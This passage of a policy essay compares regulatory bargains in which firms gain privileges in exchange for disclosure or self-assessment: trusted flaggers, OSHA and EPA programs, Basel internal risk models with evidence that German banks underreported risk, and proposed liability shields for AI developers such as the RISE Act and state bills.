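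The free-expression objection is that a government-approved body can get lawful speech removed from the internet. A platform may find it safer to remove whatever such a body reports than to defend the content, especially if it has to decide quickly. Supporters reply that the status covers only illegal content, that the platform still makes the decision, and that users can challenge a removal through the platform's complaint system, an independent dispute body or a court. Flaggers therefore cannot order removals, but platforms may still defer to them. The yearly reports cannot show whether this happens, because a high removal rate could mean either accurate notices or overcautious platforms. A coordinator could investigate by having lawyers review a random sample of removed posts without knowing who had reported them.

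### Making withdrawal credible

A threat to withdraw a status is weak if removal depends on an official's overall impression. EPA had a clear rule for Performance Track members that failed to file their annual reports, and it dropped them. It was much vaguer about performance, warning only that a member that made no progress toward its goals might lose its place. OSHA adopted a firmer rule in May 2013. When a death or catastrophe leads to an inspection, OSHA must change the site's status to inactive within ten days. No finding of fault is needed first, and the site can return if the review goes well.

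Such a rule works only if the agency learns of the event. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) reviewed 23 VPP participants that had reported a death or catastrophe over about three years, and found that OSHA had followed up properly on all of them. But there may have been more than 23. Employers must report deaths to OSHA, and if a report did not mention VPP, staff could still match the employer's name and address to a participant. This matching often failed for contractors' employees, because OSHA's lists of contractors were incomplete and about 12% of participants did not have to supply a list. The auditors recommended that OSHA collect contractor information from every participant.

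The triggers for withdrawing trusted status should be events that someone outside the firm can confirm, such as deaths, court judgments and missed deadlines. If a firm could lose its status over a minor fault it had reported itself, it would soon stop reporting such faults.

It also matters who decides whether to remove a member. At OSHA, the regional VPP manager usually leads the team that recommends a site for admission. After a death, the same manager helps to judge whether the site's safety system was at fault, and so whether the recommendation was a mistake. EPA's regional coordinators both recruited members and reviewed their applications. Even honest officials may find it hard to remove a member, since each removal makes their program look smaller and less successful. An enforcement office with no stake in the membership figures would be better placed to decide, with the program's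 staff as witnesses. The Digital Services Act leaves appointment and removal with the same coordinator, but it gives platforms a formal way to bring evidence against a flagger.

Finally, the regulator needs a system of ordinary oversight to which it can return the firms it removes. When Performance Track closed, EPA deleted the markers that identified members in its compliance database, and inspectors went back to treating them like any other facility. This was simple because the ordinary rules were still in force. Removal has less effect if the agency has too few inspectors to visit the firms it removes, so it should set aside some inspections for them each year. Firms also need time to adjust to losing some privileges. A plant that has arranged its work around storing hazardous waste for longer cannot change immediately. The regulator should fix the length of any transition when it grants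 the privilege, before a firm facing removal has reason to bargain for more time.

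## Letting firms measure their own risk: approved models in banking

Under the Basel rules, a bank can use its own statistical model of its risks, called an internal model, to set its capital requirement if it opens the model to its supervisor and wins approval. Large banks can reduce their required capital by billions of euros this way, whereas the privileges in EPA's Performance Track were worth little to most members. Researchers can also check this bargain better than most, because they can eventually compare the models' predictions with actual defaults and trading losses.

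### Capital and risk weights

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Suppose it has made €100 million of loans, using €92 million from depositors and other creditors and €8 million from its owners, which is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the owners bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank can no longer pay everyone it owes.

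Without regulation, bank owners would tend to choose less capital than is good for everyone else. They keep the profits in good years, while deposit insurance or a government rescue covers part of the losses in a disaster. These guarantees also make creditors less careful about lending to a risky bank. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, tied that minimum to risk in a simple way. Each type of asset received a risk weight between 0 and 100%, and

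capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan

Under Basel I, loans to companies generally had a risk weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a sound utility or a struggling builder. A loan to the builder earned more interest but required no more capital, which gave banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers. Basel II was meant to correct this by letting banks, from 2007, replace the fixed weight with one based on their own estimate of the borrower's risk.

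### One loan under both rules

Under the standard formula, an unsecured loan of €10 million to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100% and requires €800,000 of capital.

With an approved model, the bank estimates the probability that the company will default within a year, and a formula in the Basel rules converts this into a risk weight. In the simpler "foundation" version, regulators fix the other inputs, such as the assumption that the bank loses 45% of the loan after a default. In the "advanced" version, the bank estimates those too. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) give the results for the median German loan in their data, which has an estimated default probability of 0.38%. The table also shows what happens if that estimate is too low.

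| Method | Probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €10 million loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | Not used | 100% | €800,000 |
| Model, with the bank's estimate | 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |
| Model, if the estimate is 22% too low | 0.49% | 73% | €585,000 |
| Model, if the estimate is 29% too low | 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |

The model reduces the capital the bank needs for this loan by €281,000. The bank could instead use the original €800,000 to support about €15.4 million of similar loans.

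The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers. In an earlier draft with the same title, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) calculate that cutting a borrower's estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, while cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers the weight by only 8. A bank that wanted to save capital would therefore gain most by understating the risk of borrowers that already look safe.

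### How a bank wins approval

In Germany, a bank first gave its supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, usually by business unit, with a timetable of up to five years for moving them to the model-based approach. For each portfolio, it needed enough data on past loans to estimate default rates. It also had to show that it had used the model in its own risk management for at least three years. Supervisors examined each model and delayed approval if the data were insufficient or the results unsatisfactory. Once they approved a model, every loan in the portfolio moved to the model-based approach permanently, so the bank could not choose only the loans for which the model saved the most capital. Each year the bank had to compare the model's estimates with actual defaults and adjust the model if the two differed.

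The three years of internal use provide some assurance that the bank built its model honestly. A bank that lends using an overoptimistic model will lose money, so it has a reason to make the model accurate. But after approval the same model also sets the capital requirement, which gives the bank a reason to make it optimistic. The bank can limit its losses and keep its capital requirement low by leaving unfavorable impressions of a borrower out of the model but still considering them when it sets the interest rate. A supervisor would find this hard to prove because some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of judgment.

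Supervisors also had a great deal to examine, because many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters. Approval was expensive, so only 45 of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied applied for it, though those 45 made about half of the loans. They then expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the other banks. A bargain that only large firms can afford may help them grow larger, which is awkward because the largest banks are the ones a government is most likely to have to rescue.

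### Backtesting a trading model

Banks also use internal models for the bonds, shares and derivatives they trade. The traditional measure is value at risk. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of €10 million at the 99% level predicts that it will lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in 100. Backtesting compares these predictions with actual results, and each day when the loss exceeds the value at risk counts as an exception.

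A correct 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year, and penalties begin at five. If one day's result does not affect the next, a correct model will still reach five exceptions by chance in about 11% of years. A model whose figure covers only 98% of days will stay below five in about 44% of years, even though losses above that figure are twice as common as the bank reported.

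A bank can profit from this uncertainty by reporting too low a figure. If its daily results follow the normal distribution, a value at risk that covers 98% of days is about 12% lower than one that covers 99%. Under the traditional Basel rule, the bank multiplies its value at risk by 3 if it has had up to four exceptions, and the multiplier rises to 3.4 for five exceptions and 4 for ten or more. These penalties offset much of the gain, but on average the bank that reports the lower figure still faces a requirement about 4% below that of a bank that reports the 99% figure.

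Starting penalties at four exceptions would catch more bad models, but it would also penalize a correct model in about 24% of years. A longer test better separates correct models from bad ones. Over 1,000 days, starting penalties at 15 exceptions would penalize a correct model about 8% of the time and miss the 98% model about 10% of the time. But the supervisor would have to wait four years for the result, and the bank might have changed its model by then.

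In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which was trading credit derivatives in London, exceeded the bank's own limits on value at risk for several days. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that cut the office's measured value at risk by half, from $132 million to $66 million, and brought it back within the limits. The office kept adding to its positions and lost at least $6.2 billion, according to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated. JPMorgan's own review later found a spreadsheet error in the new model that made prices seem less volatile than they were.

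The error may have been honest, since staff had argued for some time that the old model overstated the risk. But people who need a lower number are less likely to look hard for the mistake that produced it. A supervisor can reduce this danger by requiring a bank to run both models side by side for a few months and explain the difference before relying on the new one.

### German loans under both regimes

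Loan models are harder to backtest than trading models because defaults are rare and take time to appear. But Germany's gradual approval process gave researchers a good comparison. During the transition, the same bank had some loans under an approved model and others still under the standard rule. The bank estimated the probability of default for both groups, but the estimates affected how much capital it needed only for the first group.

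Behn and colleagues compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. The table gives the averages.

| | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight, using the model formula | 49% | 59% |
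| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underpredicted defaults where their estimates affected capital, and did so in every year of the study, in both the downturn and the recovery. The shortfall was 0.5 to 1 percentage point, according to the 2015 draft. Banks slightly overpredicted defaults where the estimates had no effect on capital.

These averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrower, so the study also looks at companies that borrowed under both regimes at once. A machine-tool maker might have one loan from Bank A, whose model has been approved, and another from Bank B, whose model is still awaiting approval. Both banks are estimating the probability of the same event, because loan contracts generally put a company in default on all its loans if it defaults on any of them. Yet for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when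 they counted toward the capital requirement. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for differences between banks in each year.

The gap was also widest where banks had most to gain. For loans under approved models, banks with less capital and banks that depended more on lending for their income reported lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same company. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Using the actual default rate would have raised the capital required for €100 of unsecured lending from €1.90 to €6.10. Part of the difference between estimated and actual defaults would appear even if every bank were honest, because loans whose risk a bank underestimates by mistake end up among those it rates safest. This problem does not affect the comparisons between banks lending to the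 same company.

Behn and colleagues estimate that if capital requirements had been based on actual defaults, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for all the loans under approved models. Most of the shortfall came from the loans that banks rated safest.

A company's estimated risk barely changed when its existing loan came under an approved model, but the underprediction was worse among new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, estimates underpredicted defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it, and in 2010 by about 1 point more. No such difference appeared among loans under the standard rule. Supervisors can compare a new estimate for an existing loan with the earlier one, but a new loan often has no earlier estimate, so banks seem to have been most optimistic where supervisors were least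 likely to notice.

Supervisors mostly examined one model at a time, so any one of them would have had trouble seeing the pattern. Of 200 loans that a bank rated safest, about one would default every eight years at the estimated rate, compared with about one every year at the actual rate. A single default in the first year would arouse little suspicion, and it takes several years of data, or data from many banks, to show that the estimates are wrong.

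### Why the interest rate is the telling evidence

A bank can underestimate risk even when it isn't trying to save capital. Suppose several banks assess a company in good faith, using imperfect models. The bank with the lowest risk estimate offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the estimates banks report to the supervisor are too low on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. It could explain low estimates and high default rates, but it implies that the winning bank also charges a low interest rate, since it believes the borrower is safe.

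German banks charged an average of about 0.9 percentage points more interest on loans under approved models than on other loans. The rates were significantly higher even among loans to the same company in the same year. So the banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their reports implied.

This evidence is persuasive because a bank saves capital by giving the supervisor too low an estimate of risk, but loses money if it prices the loan on that estimate. The interest rate therefore reflects the bank's own view of the risk more closely. The size of the difference in rates is also plausible. After banks later corrected their recorded losses, losses on portfolios under approved models were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher than on the others, which is close to the extra interest the banks had charged.

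But interest rates also reflect factors such as the length of the loan and how much choice the borrower has. Banks moved the portfolios they knew best to the new approach first, and they may have had more market power over those customers. Behn and colleagues reply that market power would not explain why the underprediction was worst where banks gained most from it under the formula. That is a good argument that banks were responding to the capital rule, though it does not show that the whole difference in interest was a charge for hidden risk. The register also does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from changes in loan balances and companies' interest payments, for about 12,000 observations.

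German supervisors did not see interest rates either. They could have collected them and looked for loans with low reported risk but high interest rates. Banks that expected this comparison might move part of the interest into fees, so a supervisor should ask for the full cost of the loan to the borrower. A bank produces both its prices and its risk reports, but it could not hide the discrepancy completely without giving up income, so its prices are harder to manipulate.

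### Evidence from US banks

Syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one borrower, allow an even closer comparison. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found that large US banks differed systematically in how they rated the risk of the same loan. As Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) note in *Regulating a Model*, banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default, and their estimates explained the loans' prices less well. The second result, like the German one, suggests that these banks priced loans using information they had left out of their reports.

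*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded the value at risk reported from its own model more often in the following quarter. A bank benefits most from a lower capital requirement when it is short of capital, which is also when others most need its risk report to be accurate. The paper also found that banks with larger trading operations at the start of 2006 tended to underreport their risk more from 2006 to 2013. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that would raise their requirement.

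None of these studies proves fraud, and Behn and colleagues explicitly do not allege it. A bank has many defensible ways to build a model. If it repeatedly chooses options that require less capital, its total capital requirement can end up much too low, even if a supervisor could not call any single choice false.

### The case for models

Defenders of internal models argue that these models distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones far better than a fixed weight does. The German data support this, since approved models were better than those still awaiting approval at separating companies that later defaulted from companies that did not. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still understate the risk of all of them. Suppose three companies have true default probabilities of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and a bank reports 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. The ranking is correct and helps the bank decide whom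 to lend to, but because the estimates are too low, the bank holds too little capital against every loan and is less able to survive losses.

A second defense is that banks reach different estimates because they have different data. A regional lender that has known a company for 20 years may have good reason to think it safer than a newcomer does. Such differences are real, and a supervisor who forced every bank to agree would lose useful information. But differences in data should make some estimates too high and others too low. They do not explain why risk estimates are lower at banks short of capital, or why estimates fall once they are used to set capital requirements.

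Regulators also intended some of the saving, to reward banks for the cost of adopting models. They set the formula so that requirements would be slightly lower under models. Behn and colleagues separate this discount from underreporting by applying the model formula to loans still under the standard rule. Those loans had an average risk weight of 61.6% under the standard rule and 59% under the formula, so the intended discount was under 3 percentage points. Loans under approved models averaged 49%, a further 10 points lower.

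The rule could still have done more good than harm. Cheaper capital encouraged large banks to lend more, particularly to companies they rated as safe, and some of those companies may have deserved the credit. Behn and colleagues do not weigh this gain against the greater risk of bank failures. Their evidence shows that the rule missed its target, but not that Germany would have been better off without models.

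### When a supervisor gains by looking less

Leitner and Yilmaz show that when banks leave what they know out of their reports, demanding all of it can backfire, even if looking costs the supervisor nothing. In their example, a bank owes $1 million and is considering a project that costs $1 million and pays either $2 million or nothing. The bank could be in any of four equally likely situations.

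| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's average value to owners and creditors together | −$800,000 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 | $600,000 |
| Project's average value to the owners alone | −$170,000 | $220,000 | −$80,000 | $600,000 |

In situation 2, the project loses money overall, but the owners still want it because creditors would bear much of the loss if it failed. The supervisor wants the project only in situation 4. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies which situation applies, or a rough one that shows only whether situation 1 applies.

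Suppose the supervisor can see every model the bank builds. If the bank builds a detailed model, the supervisor allows the project only in situation 4, and the owners gain $150,000 on average. If the bank builds only a rough one, the supervisor allows the project in situations 2, 3 and 4, because it is worthwhile on average across those three. The owners gain $185,000 in that case, so the bank chooses the rough model, even though it is less informative. It therefore goes ahead with the project even in situation 3, where the project is bad for both owners and creditors.

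If the supervisor promises not to look for a second model, the bank shows the supervisor its rough model and keeps the detailed one private for its own decisions. The bank then skips the project in situation 3, which raises the average combined gain to owners and creditors from $50,000 to $100,000. The supervisor does better because the bank uses its private knowledge to avoid at least the mistakes that neither of them wants.

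The answer reverses if the bank owes only $800,000. Its owners then gain less from situation 2, and they prefer to build the detailed model even when the supervisor can see it. The supervisor should therefore look at everything, and the average gain rises to $150,000. In the general version, full monitoring is best when a bank gains a great deal or very little from better information, and less monitoring can be best when the gain is moderate.

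A lender gains a great deal from knowing which of its customers will default, so supervisors could probably inspect loan prices without discouraging banks from studying their borrowers. The argument for restraint is stronger for research that a bank could do without. Leitner and Yilmaz also find that banks produce more information when better public models exist, because the supervisor then has a source of information besides the bank's model. Supervisors may therefore get more information from banks by building good benchmarks of their own.

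### Making optimism costly

Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, assumes that a bank will choose whichever risk model suits it and examines how a regulator can give it an incentive to choose the accurate one. The paper proposes penalizing banks that reported low risk and then suffered abnormal losses.

Suppose reporting low risk saves a bank €2.4 million a year in capital costs. A safe bank has a 2% chance of an abnormal loss in any year, and a risky bank has a 20% chance. If the penalty for an abnormal loss after a low risk report is €15 million, the average penalty from reporting low risk is €300,000 a year for the safe bank and €3 million for the risky bank. The safe bank will therefore report low risk and the risky bank will not, so the supervisor doesn't have to work out which is which.

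The penalty works only if the bank can pay it. An abnormal loss leaves the bank with less money, and a supervisor may hesitate to weaken the bank further when its depositors are already nervous. A bank close to failure may ignore the penalty. Colliard's approach therefore suits losses that are large enough to be informative but too small to threaten the bank. For larger losses, the regulator has to make sure the bank holds the capital beforehand.

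### Reviews, limits and the output floor

Regulators have tried several remedies, including the Targeted Review of Internal Models, which the European Central Bank (ECB) began in 2017, three years after it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. The review involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. The ECB reported in 2021 that it had added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets (their assets weighted by risk). With a capital requirement of 8%, banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

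Who supervises a bank seems to matter as well as how closely they look. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found that banks under the ECB had to hold more capital for loans to the same company than banks still under local supervisors. Local supervisors had also treated larger banks more favorably, and the ECB removed that bias.

A second remedy is to limit what banks may model. The final Basel III reforms, agreed in 2017, end the use of the advanced approach for large companies. Banks can still estimate the probability that such a borrower will default, but not how much they would lose if it did. The reforms also set a minimum of 0.05% for the probability of default on company loans. That minimum looks too low to fix the underestimates in the German data, where banks put the average probability of default at 0.06% for the loans they rated safest and the actual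 default rate was about nine times as high.

The third remedy is the output floor, which limits how far models can reduce a bank's total requirement. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard formula. The table shows the floor's effect on two invented banks, one with an accurate model and one with an optimistic model.

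| | Bank A, accurate model | Bank B, optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets under the standard formula | €100 billion | €100 billion |
| Under an accurate model | €55 billion | €90 billion |
| Under the bank's own model | €55 billion | €75 billion |
| After the 72.5% floor | €72.5 billion | €75 billion |
| Capital required at 8% | €5.8 billion | €6 billion |

The floor requires Bank A to hold €1.4 billion of extra capital although its model is right. It does not affect Bank B, whose requirement is €1.2 billion too low. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from using models, but it does not show whether a particular model is wrong. It still helps a supervisor that cannot judge hundreds of models, because it limits the damage from any that are badly wrong. A bank that has reached the floor also gains nothing by making its models more optimistic.

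Floors can have side effects. Bank A now needs the same capital whether it makes slightly safer or slightly riskier loans, which brings back some of the distortion in the 1988 rules. In Colliard's model, banks at the floor lend less, interest rates rise, and the higher rates encourage other banks to adopt optimistic models so that they can lend more. Total risk in the banking system could even increase. But the floor applies to a bank's total rather than to each loan, so a bank can keep the 65% weight on the €10 million loan if its other assets bring the total above 72.5%.

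### The rules in late 2026

The EU has applied the output floor since January 2025. It stands at 55% in 2026 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The UK is due to introduce its version on January 1, 2027, starting at 60% and also reaching 72.5% in 2030. Both let banks keep using internal models for many loans, so supervisors still have to judge whether those models are accurate.

The United States is moving away from internal models for lending. Its largest banks now calculate their capital requirements under both the standard and model-based approaches and must use whichever is stricter, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains. A loan model can therefore raise a US bank's requirement but cannot reduce it below the standard one, which removes most of the reward for building either an optimistic model or a good one. In March 2026 the banking agencies proposed to end this double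 calculation and replace internal models for loans with a more detailed standard formula, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long-awaited Basel III endgame reproposal*.

Banks could still use trading models, but under tighter conditions. They would need supervisory approval and could use a model only for trading desks where it proved sufficiently robust, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The agencies took comments until June 18, and the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears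 Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

It makes sense to treat trading differently, because a trading desk produces a result every day, while a loan may take years to default. Approval by desk also lets a supervisor withdraw a bad model without disrupting the whole bank. But after an earlier US reform meant to capture trading risk better, the affected banks reported 35% less risk and underreported it 50% more, according to *Banks Next Top Model*. From the first year, supervisors should therefore compare each desk's predictions with its losses, and look most closely at banks that are short of capital.

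## Shielding AI developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure

Most proposals to protect AI developers from lawsuits don't require anyone to review a developer's disclosures before the protection applies. A bank supervisor, by contrast, examines a risk model before the bank benefits from it. Under these proposals, the developer publishes certain documents, and a court decides whether they were good enough only after someone is harmed and sues. The protection could be worth a great deal to developers, but it comes at the expense of injured people, who never agreed to it.

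### The RISE Act, clause by clause

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It would shield AI developers from civil liability for certain errors if they publish detailed information about their models.

The bill defines a developer as any company that trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design, or sells it under its own brand. The immunity applies only when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home could still sue the developer over a bad answer, but might not be able to if their doctor had asked the chatbot instead.

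The immunity covers errors in which output is false, misleading, fabricated or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It also covers failures to do something that the product is presented as able to do. Negligence law deals mainly with foreseeable harm, so the bill would protect developers in many of the cases they are most likely to lose.

In return, the developer must provide three things. The first is a model card, a public technical document describing the model's training data, tests, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. This prevents a company from publishing much less than its rivals, but a vague card is enough if every other company's card is vague too. Developers also have a shared interest in leaving the bar low, because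 a company that published a better card would raise it for the others.

The second is the model specification, the instructions that shape how the model behaves. It includes the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually can't see. It also includes any guiding document used in training and the directions given to people who rate the model's answers. The third is clear and conspicuous documentation that tells professionals the model's known limitations, failure modes, and suitable uses.

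Developers may redact parts of the specification, but not the model card, and only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety. They must give a written reason for each redaction when they make it. But the bill does not require any agency to review those reasons, so they might go untested until a lawsuit. In *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, VentureBeat expected industry lobbyists to seek broader redaction rights and public-interest groups to seek shorter deadlines.

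The bill gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that occurs afterward and that the missing update caused. As with other duties that run from discovery, the 30 days for a failure mode never begin if the developer doesn't look for it.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, so it mainly removes liability for carelessness and defects. The bill overrides state law where the immunity applies, but it still allows state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

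The RISE Act was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, but PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists it as still before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A doctor, a vague warning and an injured patient

Suppose a hospital uses a model that reads patients' records and suggests drug doses. Before release, the developer found that the model often missed poor kidney function when the lab result was in a scanned document. The documentation tells doctors only that the model "may make dosing errors" and that they should verify its suggestions. A doctor accepts a dose that is too high, and the patient suffers an injury for which a jury would award $2 million.

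The patient has a good argument that the developer never qualified for immunity. The bill requires clear documentation of known failure modes, and the developer knew about this one. A warning that would fit any dosing product does not describe this failure mode. The developer could reply that its rivals' warnings are just as general, but the comparison with peers applies to the model card, not to the documentation for professionals.

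A developer that lost immunity would not automatically have to pay, because the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect under state law. Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the doctor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would pay $1.4 million and the doctor $0.6 million.

If the court accepts the vague warning, the developer pays nothing. Some states let a jury assign fault to someone who is immune, in which case the patient would collect only the doctor's $0.6 million share. In other states, the doctor could owe the full $2 million but might have insurance that covers only $1 million. If the doctor had checked the dose as carefully as a reasonable doctor would, the doctor would owe nothing and the patient might recover nothing.

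If the developer instead discovered the fault after release, it would have 30 days to update its documents and would keep its immunity for an injury on day 20. For an injury on day 40, it could argue that the doctor never read the updates, so a better warning would have changed nothing. It could not make that argument about a failure it knew about when it released the model. The bill therefore treats a developer better if it finds a fault after release rather than before, which is a poor incentive for testing.

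A precise warning would have given the developer much stronger protection, even if the developer could have fixed the fault cheaply. The patient would have to show that leaving the fault in place was reckless. EPA's Audit Policy, by contrast, grants relief only to firms that correct the violations they report. US drug makers can also usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, but the warning must be adequate. Even then, in many states the patient can still claim that the drug itself was defective.

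Lummis (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, defended this division of responsibility. Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give, and the published information would help them choose their tools. That is reasonable when a professional can check the output, as a lawyer can look up a case that a model cites, but less so when the model is useful because it detects patterns that a doctor cannot see.

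### Publication, certification or conduct

Under other proposals and laws, developers can earn the relief by publishing documents, obtaining a certificate from an outside body, or behaving in a certain way.

In Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These are events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, and that involve either chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

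That last condition concerns conduct, but the developer writes the protocol, as under California's SB 53, and can promise little in it. SB 3444 also lets developers redact whatever they need to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, without giving the written reasons that the RISE Act requires. Under a more demanding alternative, a developer with a similar protocol can qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, provided that the government may release information about its evaluations of public models.

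OpenAI backed the Illinois bill SB3444 (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). But the bill missed its committee deadline in May 2026, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

California considered certification instead. Under the 2025 version of Senate Bill 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to audit developers and certify models. According to BillTrack50's summary, a developer sued over a certified model would have received a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so the certificate would mostly have given the developer persuasive evidence and perhaps a better chance of ending a weak case early.

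The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of certification, was planning a new version with a different form of legal protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, together with a law requiring AI auditors to register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a patchwork of standards. The signed version sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations". A summary by Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, lists rules on their expertise, methods and independence but no protection from lawsuits.

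The idea has spread to other states. Virginia ordered a study of verification organizations in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom later welcomed the Connecticut legislature's passage of a bill with a voluntary pilot program. In Ohio, *H. B. No. 628* would license such organizations. According to Citizen Portal, a witness told legislators that a draft provision would give developers who completed the process a rebuttable presumption in court. The witness also expected early demand from schools and health-care buyers, who might prefer suppliers with a verification mark. If buyers value the mark enough, developers may seek verification even without legal protection. California's law should provide some evidence on this once it takes effect in January 2027.

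Some laws in related areas already give companies a defense based on their conduct. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defense if it maintained and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defense to a company that discovers its own violation, for example through adversarial testing, or through internal review if it substantially complies with a recognized framework such as NIST's. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so the defense does not affect private lawsuits.

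| Proposal or law | What earns the relief | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (bill) | Publication, and documentation for professionals | Immunity for errors in professional use |
| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | Publication, and following the developer's own protocol | Immunity for mass harm |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Certification by a private body | Presumption of reasonable care |
| California SB 813, as signed | Verification by a private body | None listed in the author's summary |
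| Ohio H.B. 628 (bill) | Verification by a licensed private body | Presumption of reasonable care, in a draft provision |
| Ohio data-breach law | Conduct that meets a recognized standard | Defense to claims over poor security |
| Texas AI law | Conduct, including finding the violation oneself | Defense against the attorney general |

A court can apply a publication test quickly by checking that the documents exist and contain the required items. A conduct test is much closer to the question a court would consider without a shield, so it saves developers less time and money but gives them a better reason to be careful. Under certification, people with more technical knowledge than a court make the decision, and they make it earlier. The value of certification depends on whether certifiers can afford to refuse a paying client.

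### The securities safe harbor

In 1995, Congress tried a shield based on warnings. Companies that forecast their sales or profits had risked lawsuits from shareholders when results fell short and the share price dropped. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act protects listed companies from private suits over such forward-looking statements if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany the forecast and identify important factors that could upset it. It also protects them if the shareholders cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false or misleading. The securities regulator, the SEC, can still bring its own cases.

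The law seems to have encouraged companies to disclose more. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that more computer and pharmaceutical companies issued forecasts in the year after the law passed, and that they issued more forecasts on average. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of lawsuits, which suggests that the law was at least partly responsible. The forecasts did not become noticeably less accurate.

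Later evidence complicates this. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) studied court decisions that changed the risk of lawsuits for only some companies. When the risk fell, the affected companies issued fewer forecasts than the others, and when it rose they issued more. The effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news. But *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them.

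These results can be consistent with each other. A company that fears a lawsuit has reason to avoid optimistic forecasts that may prove wrong, and to announce bad news early, before more investors buy at too high a price. A shield weakens both incentives, so it could increase disclosure overall but reduce disclosure of bad news, which is what doctors and their patients most need from an AI developer.

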